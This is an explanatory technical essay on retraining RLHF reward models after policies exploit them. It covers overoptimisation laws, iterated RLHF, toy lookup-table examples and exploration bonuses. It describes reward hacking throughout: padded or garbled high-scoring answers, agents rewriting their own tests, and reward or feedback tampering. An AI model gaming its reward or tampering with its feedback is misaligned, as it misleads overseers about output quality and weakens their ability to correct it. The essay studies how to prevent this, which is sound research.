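# Retraining Reward Models on Discovered Exploits

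## What a reward model is and how a policy exploits it

A reward model is a neural network that gives an answer a numerical score. Developers train it on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and then use its scores to train a second model, the policy, which writes the answers. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has become a standard way of steering large language models. However, training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, and some answers score well without being good.

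*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early case from OpenAI. The team trained language models to write very short summaries of Reddit posts. To see what would happen, they deliberately overtrained some policies, raising the score of one reward model as far as training could. One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, and the human-written summary contains little more than that. An overtrained policy wrote of a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, added a string of question marks and some remarks on negative effects, and closed with an obscene demand to change an unspecified policy. It summarised a post about a broken fridge and another about a roommate's rent in nearly the same phrases. The team points out that the rough gist of each post survives, but nobody would choose these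 summaries over the human-written ones.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from several sources (the current policy, the initial policy, the human-written reference and some simple baselines) and sent them in pairs to paid labellers, who picked the better one. They published 64,832 of these comparisons. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a test subset, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so even careful people disagree about a quarter of the time.

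To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 4 about 98%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' choices more probable under this formula. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller agreed with the model and 1.31 if not.

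Labels drawn with the formula can be very noisy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used it to draw labels for 300,000 pairs of answers from a large reward model's scores, and 33.6% of the labels went to the answer with the lower score.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary; Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries. More importantly, labels directly constrain the scores of only those answers that somebody compared. The network scores all other answers based on whatever resemblances it has learned.

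### Training the policy on the score

In the usual setup, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the whole of it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (commonly PPO, proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

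R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 100 times more likely than it was at the start, log(π/π₀) is 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the answer needs 0.46 more points of reward to offset the penalty. The average of this logarithm over the trained policy's answers is the KL divergence, the standard measure of how far the policy has moved. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its output near the sort of text the reward model saw in training.

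The starting policy writes answers much like the ones that labellers compared, so the reward model's scores on them are somewhat informative. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they are good or the reward model scores them too highly, because the score doesn't distinguish the two. Some of the overrated answers were rare at the start, so few or no labellers judged anything like them.

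*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this exploitation with a small numerical model. Its proxy score overrates two poor outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. As optimisation strengthens, the true reward first rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, because most of what the score favours is better. With further optimisation, the two overrated outputs come to dominate, and the true reward falls to about 0.40.

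The same thing happens in arithmetic puzzles, where anyone can check the answer. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) trains a policy to combine given numbers to reach a target. When the policy was trained with PPO and no KL penalty, its performance soon dropped to zero. Asked to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 6, it produced a chain of sums ending in 22. The reward model gave this answer 3.28, while the true reward was 0. Late in training, the policy tended to repeat a few wrong answers like this one.

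### Exploits, scoring errors and tampering

An exploit is an answer that the policy learns to produce in training and that the checker scores much higher than the designer's intent warrants. The checker here is a reward model, but it could also be a program or a list of rules. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports three recurring patterns in PPO training: incoherent text filled with high-scoring words, excessive length, and answers that stay on topic but don't address the request. In one example, the user asked for a price comparison with Las Vegas and got a long passage about Caribbean travel.

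Exploits also reach products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces unusually frequent mentions of goblins by the company's models to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to responses outside that personality. OpenAI does not state whether a learned model computed the signal. This makes little difference for the policy, because training amplified the behavior that the signal scored too highly.

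Many scoring errors never become exploits. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues tended to favour long summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. This error does little harm while the policy writes summaries of ordinary length, but if the policy starts padding them to score higher, the padded summaries are exploits. Reward models have many harmless errors and can still be useful. Policies with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on such a model, beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a supervised model ten times their size did so in 43%.

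Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering from gaming a reward function. They define tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. A system tampers if it rewrites the program that computes its reward or interferes with the feedback from which the reward function learns, which they call feedback tampering. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, draw a similar distinction and explain why it matters in practice. A more accurate reward model is the remedy for gaming, but it may not help against tampering, and developers may have to secure the software, the hardware and the channel through which feedback arrives. Much of the literature calls both "reward hacking". One example is *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian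 and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers behavior ranging from padded answers to agents that rewrite their own tests.

Leike and colleagues held that improving the reward model can in principle solve gaming. They said that whether it can do so in practice is one of the biggest open questions about the approach, and possibly its greatest weakness.

### Overoptimisation and the gold-reward method

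Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. Training past the point where true quality starts to fall, even though the score keeps rising, is called overoptimisation.

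Measuring overoptimisation properly takes a great many human judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to stand in for ordinary, fallible reward models. They then optimised against a small model and used the gold model to measure the true quality at each point.

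They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO and using best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the small model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but its output distribution still has a KL divergence from the original policy of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for a thousand samples.

Both methods gave the same broad picture. The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

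best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants, and this β has nothing to do with the penalty strength above. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β governs the decline. The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so it peaks at d = α/2β, and by twice that distance all the gain is gone. The team fitted this form on data up to n = 1,000 and only afterwards ran n = 60,000 to test it, which makes it a real prediction.

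Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later. Somewhat surprisingly, a larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty did no better than stopping training early, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Random error in the scores doesn't explain why quality falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the small model's score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed. Selecting on that score then yields half a point of real gain for each point of apparent gain, and the real gain never turns negative. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers that have moved outside the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better among the labelled ones, the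 reward model may reward length itself, even in answers far longer than any that were compared.

Later work has broadly supported the law. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-reward method with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to test the effect of adding labels. The peak gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were strictly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the peak by only about 40%. They tested selection among sampled answers, not reinforcement learning.

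Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the gold-reward method can't detect any mismatch between what labellers choose and what the designer wants, because the gold model is correct by definition.

Gao and colleagues trained each reward model once and did not retrain it while they optimised against it, so nothing the policy found could change how the model scored outputs. Leike and colleagues show an extreme case in Atari games. When they trained a new agent against a frozen reward model, the score from the reward model rose while the actual game score fell sharply. They observe that without further feedback, nobody can correct the loopholes the agent discovers. Aouad and colleagues likewise assume that the compared pairs were chosen without any knowledge of which answers are good, and they leave adaptive label collection to future work.

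Gao and colleagues considered retraining the reward model on fresh labels, but only in theory. If α and β stay constant from round to round and the distances add up, covering a total distance d in k rounds instead of one raises the final gold score by β d log k. The loss from noise in the scores, which they associate with α, does not change. This result depends heavily on the coefficients staying constant. Each round would add correctly labelled answers that the previous round's policy had learned to produce, including exploits, and a reward model trained on them may not generalise as the first one did. It might come closer to the labellers' judgement everywhere, or only learn to give low scores to the exploits in its training data.

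## Revising the policy, the checker, or both

A developer who finds an exploit can change the policy, the checker or both. Before anyone trained language models on preferences, software engineers had a precise procedure for changing only one of the two. It is a good starting point because success is clearly defined in that setting.

### Revising a candidate against a fixed checker

*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a program synthesis system that completes a partial program. The programmer leaves holes in place of the difficult details and writes a specification, which is either a simple reference program whose output the finished program must match or a set of unit tests it must pass. In the smallest example, the partial program multiplies x by an unknown constant, the specification requires the result to equal x + x, and the system fills in 2.

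Larger problems can have more than 2³⁰⁰ possible completions, so the system can't try them all. It uses counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which works as follows:

1. Pick one input at random.
2. Find a candidate program that meets the specification on every input collected so far.
3. Search for an input on which this candidate breaks the specification.
4. If the search finds one, add it to the collection and go back to step 2. If it finds none, return the candidate to the programmer.

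In the small example, the random input might be 0. Any constant works for that input, so the synthesiser might propose 5. The validation step then finds that 5 fails at x = 1, and the only constant that works for both inputs is 2.

Each counterexample eliminates the failed candidate and every other candidate that fails on the same input. Later candidates must also pass on that input, so an eliminated candidate can't return. With a finite number of candidates, the loop must end, but in the worst case this takes a very long time. In one benchmark, the system had to fill in a blank table for adding two 4-bit numbers. It needed as many rounds as there were inputs, because each counterexample supplied one entry. Most useful programs have more structure. For part of the AES encryption cipher, the system worked out over 1,024 constants after only 600 candidates. Solar-Lezama explains this with an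 empirical hypothesis that a few inputs usually cover all the corner cases.

In this one-sided refinement, the candidate changes each round, the specification stays the same, and success means passing the specification. In another of his examples, the specification requires a linear function whose value lies between 2x + y and 2x + y + 2. The system returns 2x + y, but 2x + y + 1 would also pass. If the programmer wanted 2x + y + 1, no counterexample would reveal the mistake. A candidate can also pass without meeting the specification on every input. Solar-Lezama's system checks inputs only up to a set bound, and *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) notes that the source of counterexamples need not be able to prove a program correct.

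Training a policy against a frozen reward model is also one-sided refinement, where the policy is the candidate and the reward model is the specification. Programmers can usually justify treating their specification as the definition of success, because they wrote it to describe what they want. A reward model is only an estimate from a sample of judgements, so a candidate can exploit it by passing while still being bad.

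### Revising the checker

CEGIS borrows from an older technique, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which revises the checker. A verifier looks for errors in a simplified model of a system because the full model is too large to search. The errors it finds are sometimes impossible in the real system, so a second procedure tests each one against the full model. If the error is impossible there, the procedure refines the simplified model to exclude it. The full model never changes and serves as the reference.

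Retraining a reward model on an exploit repairs the checker much as abstraction refinement does, except that it removes a false approval rather than false alarms. Both repairs need something more trustworthy than the checker to determine that the checker was wrong.

In some systems the checker is partly a record of past failures. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes a loop in which an AI agent repairs code and a gate accepts or rejects the repairs. Each accepted counterexample records a rule that the repair must preserve and a known bad repair that the gate must reject. The gate gets stricter with each recorded failure, but the records alone don't make it better at judging new kinds of failure.

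### Revising both

Two-sided refinement changes the policy and the checker in turn. The phrase is only a description, and the literature usually calls the procedure iterated or online RLHF. One round goes like this:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model.
2. Sample answers from the trained policy, usually two for each prompt.
3. Ask the labeller which answer in each pair is better.
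4. Retrain the reward model with the new comparisons included.
5. Return to step 1 with the new reward model.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe this loop in detail in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with a gold reward model as the labeller. Since overoptimisation comes mainly from answers outside the reward model's training data, training the next reward model on fresh labels for the current policy's answers should reduce it. They ask whether this resolves overoptimisation, postpones it, or produces one form of it after another.

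In each round of the loop, the new reward model can train on the latest comparisons only, on all comparisons so far, or on a fixed-size sample drawn from every round. The policy can restart from its original version or continue from the last round's version. Wolf and colleagues start each new reward model from the same checkpoint, so information about earlier exploits reaches it only through its training data.

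The reward model changes in every round, so passing it can't define success. The labeller stays fixed, so the labeller's judgements become the standard. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) formalises this by assuming a "preference oracle", a fixed function that gives the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to another. Its theory measures how close the policy gets to the best policy under the oracle.

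In practice, the labeller is often another reward model. Dong and colleagues couldn't afford human labels, so they trained a reward model on public preference datasets, froze it and used it for all the new labels. In each of three rounds, they sampled 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The frozen model ranked each prompt's answers, and the best and worst became a new pair for training the policy. Although every round collects new labels, this is one-sided refinement, because only the policy changes and nothing corrects the frozen model. The frozen model slightly favoured long answers, and Dong and colleagues suggest that this bias may be why the trained policy's answers were significantly longer than the starting policy's.

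A program can also serve as the reference. *Cooper* (2025) trains a policy and its reward model at the same time and relies on rule-based checks. When these checks accept an answer, it is very likely correct. The paper's experiments suggest that updating the reward model during training reduces exploitation. Such rules need answers in a checkable form, which most chatbot requests don't have.

### Three places the loop could end

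For an answer y, let I(y) be its worth by the designer's intent, L(y) the labeller's judgement and r(y) the reward model's score. After many rounds, r could have become any of these:

- The intent. The scores match I, so the answer with the highest score is the one the designer would choose.
- The labeller's judgements. The scores match L on every answer, including those that the labeller gets wrong.
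- A list of rejected exploits. The scores match L on the answers that the policy has already produced, and on all other answers they are whatever they were at the start.

If the labeller always judges as the designer would, the labeller's judgements match the designer's intent. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues base their approach on the assumption that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough from feedback. They note that with unlimited data of the right kind, even a lookup table, which stores a separate score for every case, would be enough. With a realistic amount of data, the reward model has to generalise from the cases it was trained on.

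Developers running the loop can't easily tell which of the three they are approaching, because they get new labels only for answers that the current policy produces. On those answers, a list of rejected exploits agrees with the labeller just as often as a perfect copy of the labeller would.

### Five answers and a lookup table

A small invented example shows how the end points can differ. One prompt has five possible answers, and the reward model is a lookup table with one score for each. The policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. The labeller then scores that answer on the same scale, and the new score replaces the old one. Changing one entry doesn't affect the others, whereas retraining a neural network would also change its scores for similar answers, making them more or less accurate.

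| Answer | Intent | Labeller | Starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| E | 0 | 8 | 7 |

A is the best answer, but the reward model scores it lowest. The labeller notices that the reward model scores C and D far too highly. E is worthless but looks good to the labeller, as a polished answer with invented sources might.

In run 1, the policy starts with C, because 9 is the highest score.

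| Round | Answer given | Score before labelling | Labeller's judgement | Worth by intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | D | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | E | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | E | 8 | 8 | 0 |

After round 3, E has 8 points and the next-highest answer, B, has 6. The policy gives E again and the labeller again scores it 8, so the loop stops on E, even though that answer is worthless.

Without patches, the policy would have kept giving C, which is worth 4. Both patches in this run were correct, but together they made the policy worse, because they removed the two exploits that the labeller could recognise and left the one that the labeller couldn't. Yet the sum of the gaps between score and intent over the five answers fell from 25 to 14. A reward model's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the highest-scoring answers, because the policy gives those answers.

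Run 2 has the same starting scores and a labeller who sees through E and judges it 0.

| Round | Answer given | Score before labelling | Labeller's judgement | Worth by intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | D | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | E | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | B | 7 | 7 | 7 |

This time the loop stops on B, a good result worth 7, where the unpatched policy got 4. The total gap between scores and intent has fallen from 25 to 5, and the remaining gap is all on A. A still has its starting score of 4, so the policy never gives it, and therefore nobody labels it.

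The two runs fall short of the intent for different reasons. In run 1, the score for E matches the labeller's judgement, and both are wrong. More labels for E would also be 8s, so the remedy has to be a better judgement of E. In run 2, every label is correct, and so is the score of every labelled answer. The loop needs a label for A, but the reward model's scores don't lead it to collect one.

Run 1 contains both failures. A was unlabelled there too, and if the policy had tried it, the labeller would have judged it a 9 and the policy would have switched from E to A. The switch depends on how much the labeller overrated E. If the labeller had judged E a 10, the policy would give E even with all five answers labelled.

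### What stopping guarantees

The loop stops when the current answer's label is at least as high as every other score in the table. Those scores are labels for answers that have already come up and starting scores for the rest. The final answer's label is therefore at least as high as the starting score of every untried answer, but the labeller might have rated some of those answers higher.

Now suppose that no starting score is below the labeller's judgement. If the loop stops on y*, then for every untried answer y,

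L(y*) ≥ r₀(y) ≥ L(y)

where r₀ is the starting score. The loop then always ends on the labeller's favourite answer, however badly the reward model overrated other answers at the start. With this kind of table, too high a starting score only costs a label, while too low a starting score can hide the best answer permanently.

This suggests adding a bonus to answers that nobody has labelled. With 5 extra points for each unlabelled answer, A starts at 9, B at 11, C at 14, D at 13 and E at 12. The policy then tries C, D, E, B and A in that order and stays on A, with either labeller. This requires labels for all five answers. A language model can write far too many answers to label them all, so in practice the bonus only helps if the reward model can learn something about other answers from a label on one.

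The results of these runs also depend on corrections lasting. Suppose instead that each new table starts from the original scores and applies only the latest label. In round 1, C falls to 4. In round 2, the policy gives D, which falls to 1, but C returns to 9. In round 3, the policy gives C again, and D returns to 8. The policy then alternates between C and D forever. Something similar could happen if developers retrain a reward model from a fixed checkpoint on only the newest comparisons, unless those comparisons happen to cover the old exploits.

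A loop that has stopped changing may therefore have reached any of several states. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies predictive models whose use changes the data they later have to predict. It calls a model stable if it has the lowest possible error on the data its own use produces, so retraining it changes nothing. Both runs end with a stable table. In run 1 the table predicts an 8 for E and the labeller gives an 8, and in run 2 it predicts a 7 for B and the labeller gives a 7. The error on fresh answers is zero in both cases, although E is worth 0 and B is worth 7.

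Most research on retraining examines whether the process settles. The 2020 paper proves that it does if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the training objective meets certain conditions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves convergence even when the model's influence on the data is very large, provided that the data contain what it calls a nonzero stable signal and that training is suitably regularised. These results are about prediction, and they don't show that the answer a policy settles on is a good one.

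### Sampling and the answer nobody tried

The example's policy always gives its top answer. Real policies sample, so they sometimes give an answer with a lower score, and the KL penalty controls how often. If β is the strength of the penalty, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the probability under the starting policy. Take the scores at the end of run 2, when B has 7 and A has 4, and a starting policy that finds all five answers equally likely. With β at 1, the policy gives A about 4.5% of the time, so A would probably come up within a few dozen samples. The labeller would judge it a 9, and the loop would move on to the best answer. With β at 0.5, A comes up about once in 400 samples. With β at 0.1, it comes up about once in ten trillion.

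*Exploratory Preference Optimization*, by Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), proves the same effect for a case with only two possible answers. The version of the loop it analyses draws both answers in every pair from the current policy and trains directly on the labels. For small enough β, there is a starting policy for which, with a probability that doesn't shrink as β falls, every policy in the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds stays at least 1/8 below the best attainable penalised reward. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The starting policy in the proof rarely gives the better answer, so the loop may not sample it in time. This is a worst case and doesn't show that typical starting policies are this bad. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) argues more generally that sampling which relies only on the policy's own randomness may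 never reach the best answer.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their method always trains on the current best estimate of the labeller's preferences and adds no bonus for untried answers. Each round compares one answer from the current policy with one from the starting policy. They prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only logarithmically with T. This is because, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the KL penalty never makes an answer more than exp(1/β) times more or less likely than it was at the start. Every answer the starting policy could write therefore keeps some probability, and the loop can still discover it.

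The bound also contains the factor exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. So the two results are compatible. A strong penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where ordinary sampling will find most of what there is to find. A weak penalty lets the policy move far away, where ordinary sampling may take impractically long to correct a low score. Wu and colleagues' bound is an upper limit, so the real shortfall could be much smaller. In their simulations, the simple method did about as well as more elaborate ones.

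Developers also want a weak penalty if the policy is to learn something new. Xie and colleagues add a term to the training objective that lowers the probability of answers already drawn from the starting policy, which shifts probability towards other answers. In a preliminary experiment, their method matched the alternatives with significantly less preference data. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) finds the same exponential growth in a related version of the loop, where policies compete for the labeller's preference. Its practical method deliberately searches for answers in poorly covered regions, and it beat the standard methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same amount of compute.

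Leike and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to be accurate on behaviour the policy has never shown, so that it can draw the policy towards good behaviour it hasn't tried and keep it away from bad behaviour before it happens. They point out that feedback on what the policy has already done is only reactive. Exploration can help the loop find A by trying more answers, though some of them will be bad. It doesn't correct a mistaken judgement of E, because all of these proofs measure success by the labeller's preferences.

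## Errors the policy finds and errors it never visits

Run 2 of the five-answer example stopped on B, 2 points below A on the labeller's scale, although the labeller made no mistakes. Simple algebra splits this gap into errors that patching can fix and errors that it can't.

### Splitting the shortfall

Let y* be the answer the labeller rates highest and ŷ the answer the policy settles on. The shortfall is L(y*) − L(ŷ). Subtracting and adding the reward model's scores for both answers changes nothing, so

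L(y*) − L(ŷ) = [L(y*) − r(y*)] + [r(y*) − r(ŷ)] + [r(ŷ) − L(ŷ)]

The left-hand bracket is how far the reward model under-rates the best answer, relative to the labeller's judgement. The middle bracket is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. The right-hand bracket is how far the reward model over-rates the answer the policy found.

If the policy gives the answer with the highest score, r(ŷ) is at least as large as r(y*), and the middle bracket is at most zero. Dropping it leaves a bound:

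shortfall ≤ under-rating of the best answer + over-rating of the found answer

At the end of run 2, the labeller judges A a 9 and the reward model scores it 4, while B has 7 from both. The three brackets are 5, −3 and 0, which add up to 2. Here are the brackets in every round of run 2, before the labeller's new judgement goes into the table:

| Round | Answer found | Under-rating of A | Score of A minus score of found answer | Over-rating of found answer | Shortfall |
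|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | D | 5 | −4 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | E | 5 | −3 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | B | 5 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | B | 5 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

Patching eventually brings the over-rating down to zero, but the first patch raises it from 5 to 7 because removing C exposes D, which the reward model overrates even more. The under-rating of A stays at 5 in every round because nobody labels A. The bound therefore falls from 10 to 5, and patching more exploits can't lower it further. Retraining a neural network might also change A's score, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it rises.

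Slightly under-rating the best answer does little damage. Once the reward model's score for the answer the policy found matches that answer's label, the answer can be worse than the best one by at most the size of that under-rating. If the reward model had scored A at 8 instead of 4, the policy would have tried A before stopping on B.

The same split works for a policy that samples many different answers, with each L and r replaced by its average over those answers. The KL penalty doesn't depend on which scores we use, so it cancels out of the two outer brackets. The middle bracket is then at most zero if the policy maximises the penalised score. If training stops early, that bracket can be positive, but by no more than the gap between the policy's penalised score and the maximum.

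When labels come as comparisons, the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Adding 2 points to every score would cut the under-rating of A by 2 and raise the over-rating of B by 2. Only the sum of the two errors is independent of the zero point. In run 2, the reward model puts A 3 points below B and the labeller puts it 2 points above, so they disagree about this pair by 5 points. A comparison between A and B would reveal the disagreement, but the policy has to write A first.

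### Apple tasting

Learning theorists studied this asymmetry long before RLHF. In the standard model of online learning, a learner accepts or rejects items one at a time and sees the correct decision after each. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, introduced a variant in which the learner gets feedback only on the items it accepts. Someone who sorts apples by tasting the promising ones discovers every bad apple she tastes, but never learns which of the apples she threw away were good. Similarly, a bank sees whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Harris, Podimata and Wu, in *Strategic Apple Tasting*, give lending and hiring as typical cases.

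When the policy finds an exploit, a labeller judges it and retraining lowers the reward model's score for it. A good answer that the reward model underrates tends to stay underrated, because the policy learns to avoid it and labellers can only judge answers the policy has written.

A sorter who learns an apple's quality only by tasting it must taste some that look bad to find the good ones among them. Suppose apples come from a very large number of numbered trees, at most one tree bears good fruit, and 10,000 apples arrive in a row. If the sorter is told the quality of every apple, she can reject everything until she hears that she rejected a good one, so she makes at most one mistake. If she gets feedback only on the apples she tastes, rejecting everything could mean throwing away 10,000 good apples without noticing.

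Suppose instead that she tastes apples from untried trees with probability p. She bites into at most about 10,000p bad apples, and if the good tree exists, she throws away about 1/p good apples before she first tastes one. Setting p to 1/100 makes each number about 100, the square root of 10,000. Raising p further means more bad bites but fewer good apples thrown away.

*Apple Tasting* (2024) proves a general version of this for problems where some rule available to the learner classifies every item correctly. With one-sided feedback, the best possible learner's expected number of mistakes over T rounds either stays constant, grows like √T or grows like T, depending on the problem. The √T case doesn't exist with full feedback, where the expected number of mistakes on those same problems stays constant.

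The tasting doesn't have to be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* constructs the first widely applicable learner for this setting that doesn't use randomness, which all previously known learners did except on some degenerate problems. Over T rounds, its number of mistakes grows only slightly faster than √T.

### Exploration bonuses and run 3

An exploration bonus adds points to unlabelled answers to encourage the policy to try ones whose quality is uncertain. Run 3 starts with the same scores as run 2 and uses the same labeller, who is not fooled by E. Each unlabelled answer gets 6 extra points until the labeller judges it.

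| Round | Answer given | Score with bonus | Labeller's judgement | Shortfall against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | D | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | E | 13 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | B | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 6 | A | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The first four rounds are the same as in run 2. B then has a score of 7, and A, which the policy hasn't tried yet, has a score of 10. The policy gives A, the labeller scores it 9, and no other answer scores higher. All five answers now have labels, and the loop ends on the best one.

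The three brackets explain why this works. The largest under-rating in the table is 5, so adding 6 points makes the best answer's under-rating zero or negative. The shortfall then can't exceed the found answer's score, including the bonus, minus its label. In run 3 those differences are 11, 13, 13, 5, 1 and 0, and the shortfall never exceeds them. Each round therefore either gives a nearly optimal answer or produces a label that corrects a large error. Learning theorists call this approach optimism in the face of uncertainty, and much of the theory of online RLHF relies on it.

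The size of the bonus is hard to choose because the developer doesn't know how much the reward model underrates the best answer. In this example, a bonus of 4 points would have been enough for the policy to try A, but a bonus of 2 points would have raised A's score only to 6, and the loop would have stopped on B as before.

Run 3 needs only one more label than run 2, because run 2 had already tried every answer except A. Exploration would take far more labels if the table also contained 1,000 mediocre answers, all correctly scored at 5. Run 2 would never try them. In run 3 the bonus raises their scores to 11, above A's 10, so the policy gives all of them before it tries A, and the loop needs 1,005 labels instead of 5. Each of those 1,000 extra rounds yields an answer worth 5, when B was available at 7. After the loop finds A, it takes another 1,000 rounds of giving A instead of B to make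 up for the loss.

Adding the same bonus to every untried answer leaves their order unchanged, so the labeller must still judge everything that the reward model ranks above A. Better methods give a larger bonus where the reward model's score is less certain. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, measure this uncertainty by looking for a rival model that nearly agrees with the current one on the labelled pairs but disagrees with it on new ones. If every model that nearly agrees on the labelled pairs also agrees on the new ones, labelling the new pairs adds little information. In the extended example, a few labels on mediocre answers might settle the scores of the other mediocre answers, and the bonus could then go to A much sooner.

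A developer who can't get any more labels should lower the scores of poorly covered answers, an approach called pessimism. This guards against over-rating, but how far the trained policy falls short of the best one then depends on how well the existing labels cover the best policy's answers. Ye and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind, then argue that the coverage it needs is unrealistic for long answers. They cite training runs in which the policy became, on average, more than exp(25) (about 72 billion) times as likely as the starting policy to write its answers. They also measured a KL divergence of 456.4 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. Labels on one model's answers may tell developers little about the other's best answers, so Ye and colleagues recommend collecting new labels during training.

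### Bonuses without a count of the labels

A language model almost never writes exactly the same long answer twice, so counting labels per answer is useless. Estimating uncertainty directly in a large neural network is also difficult. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid both by changing how the reward model learns. It minimises

ℓ(r) − α J*(r)

where ℓ(r) is the usual penalty for mispredicting the labelled comparisons, J*(r) is the highest penalised score that any policy could achieve if r were correct, and α is the strength of the bonus. Among reward models that fit the labels about equally well, this favours the one that promises the most. Raising the score of an answer that labellers have repeatedly rejected makes ℓ worse, so training tends to raise scores that the labels leave open.

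Computing J* seems to require training a new policy for every candidate reward model, but there is a shortcut. Let π_r be the best policy under r, and Z the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. The formula for the best policy under the KL penalty then rearranges to r(y) = β log[π_r(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z, and J*(r) turns out to equal β log Z. Cen and colleagues then fix the zero point by requiring the average score over a chosen set of reference answers to be 0. Averaging the rearranged formula over those answers gives

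J*(r) = −β × average of log[π_r(y)/π₀(y)]

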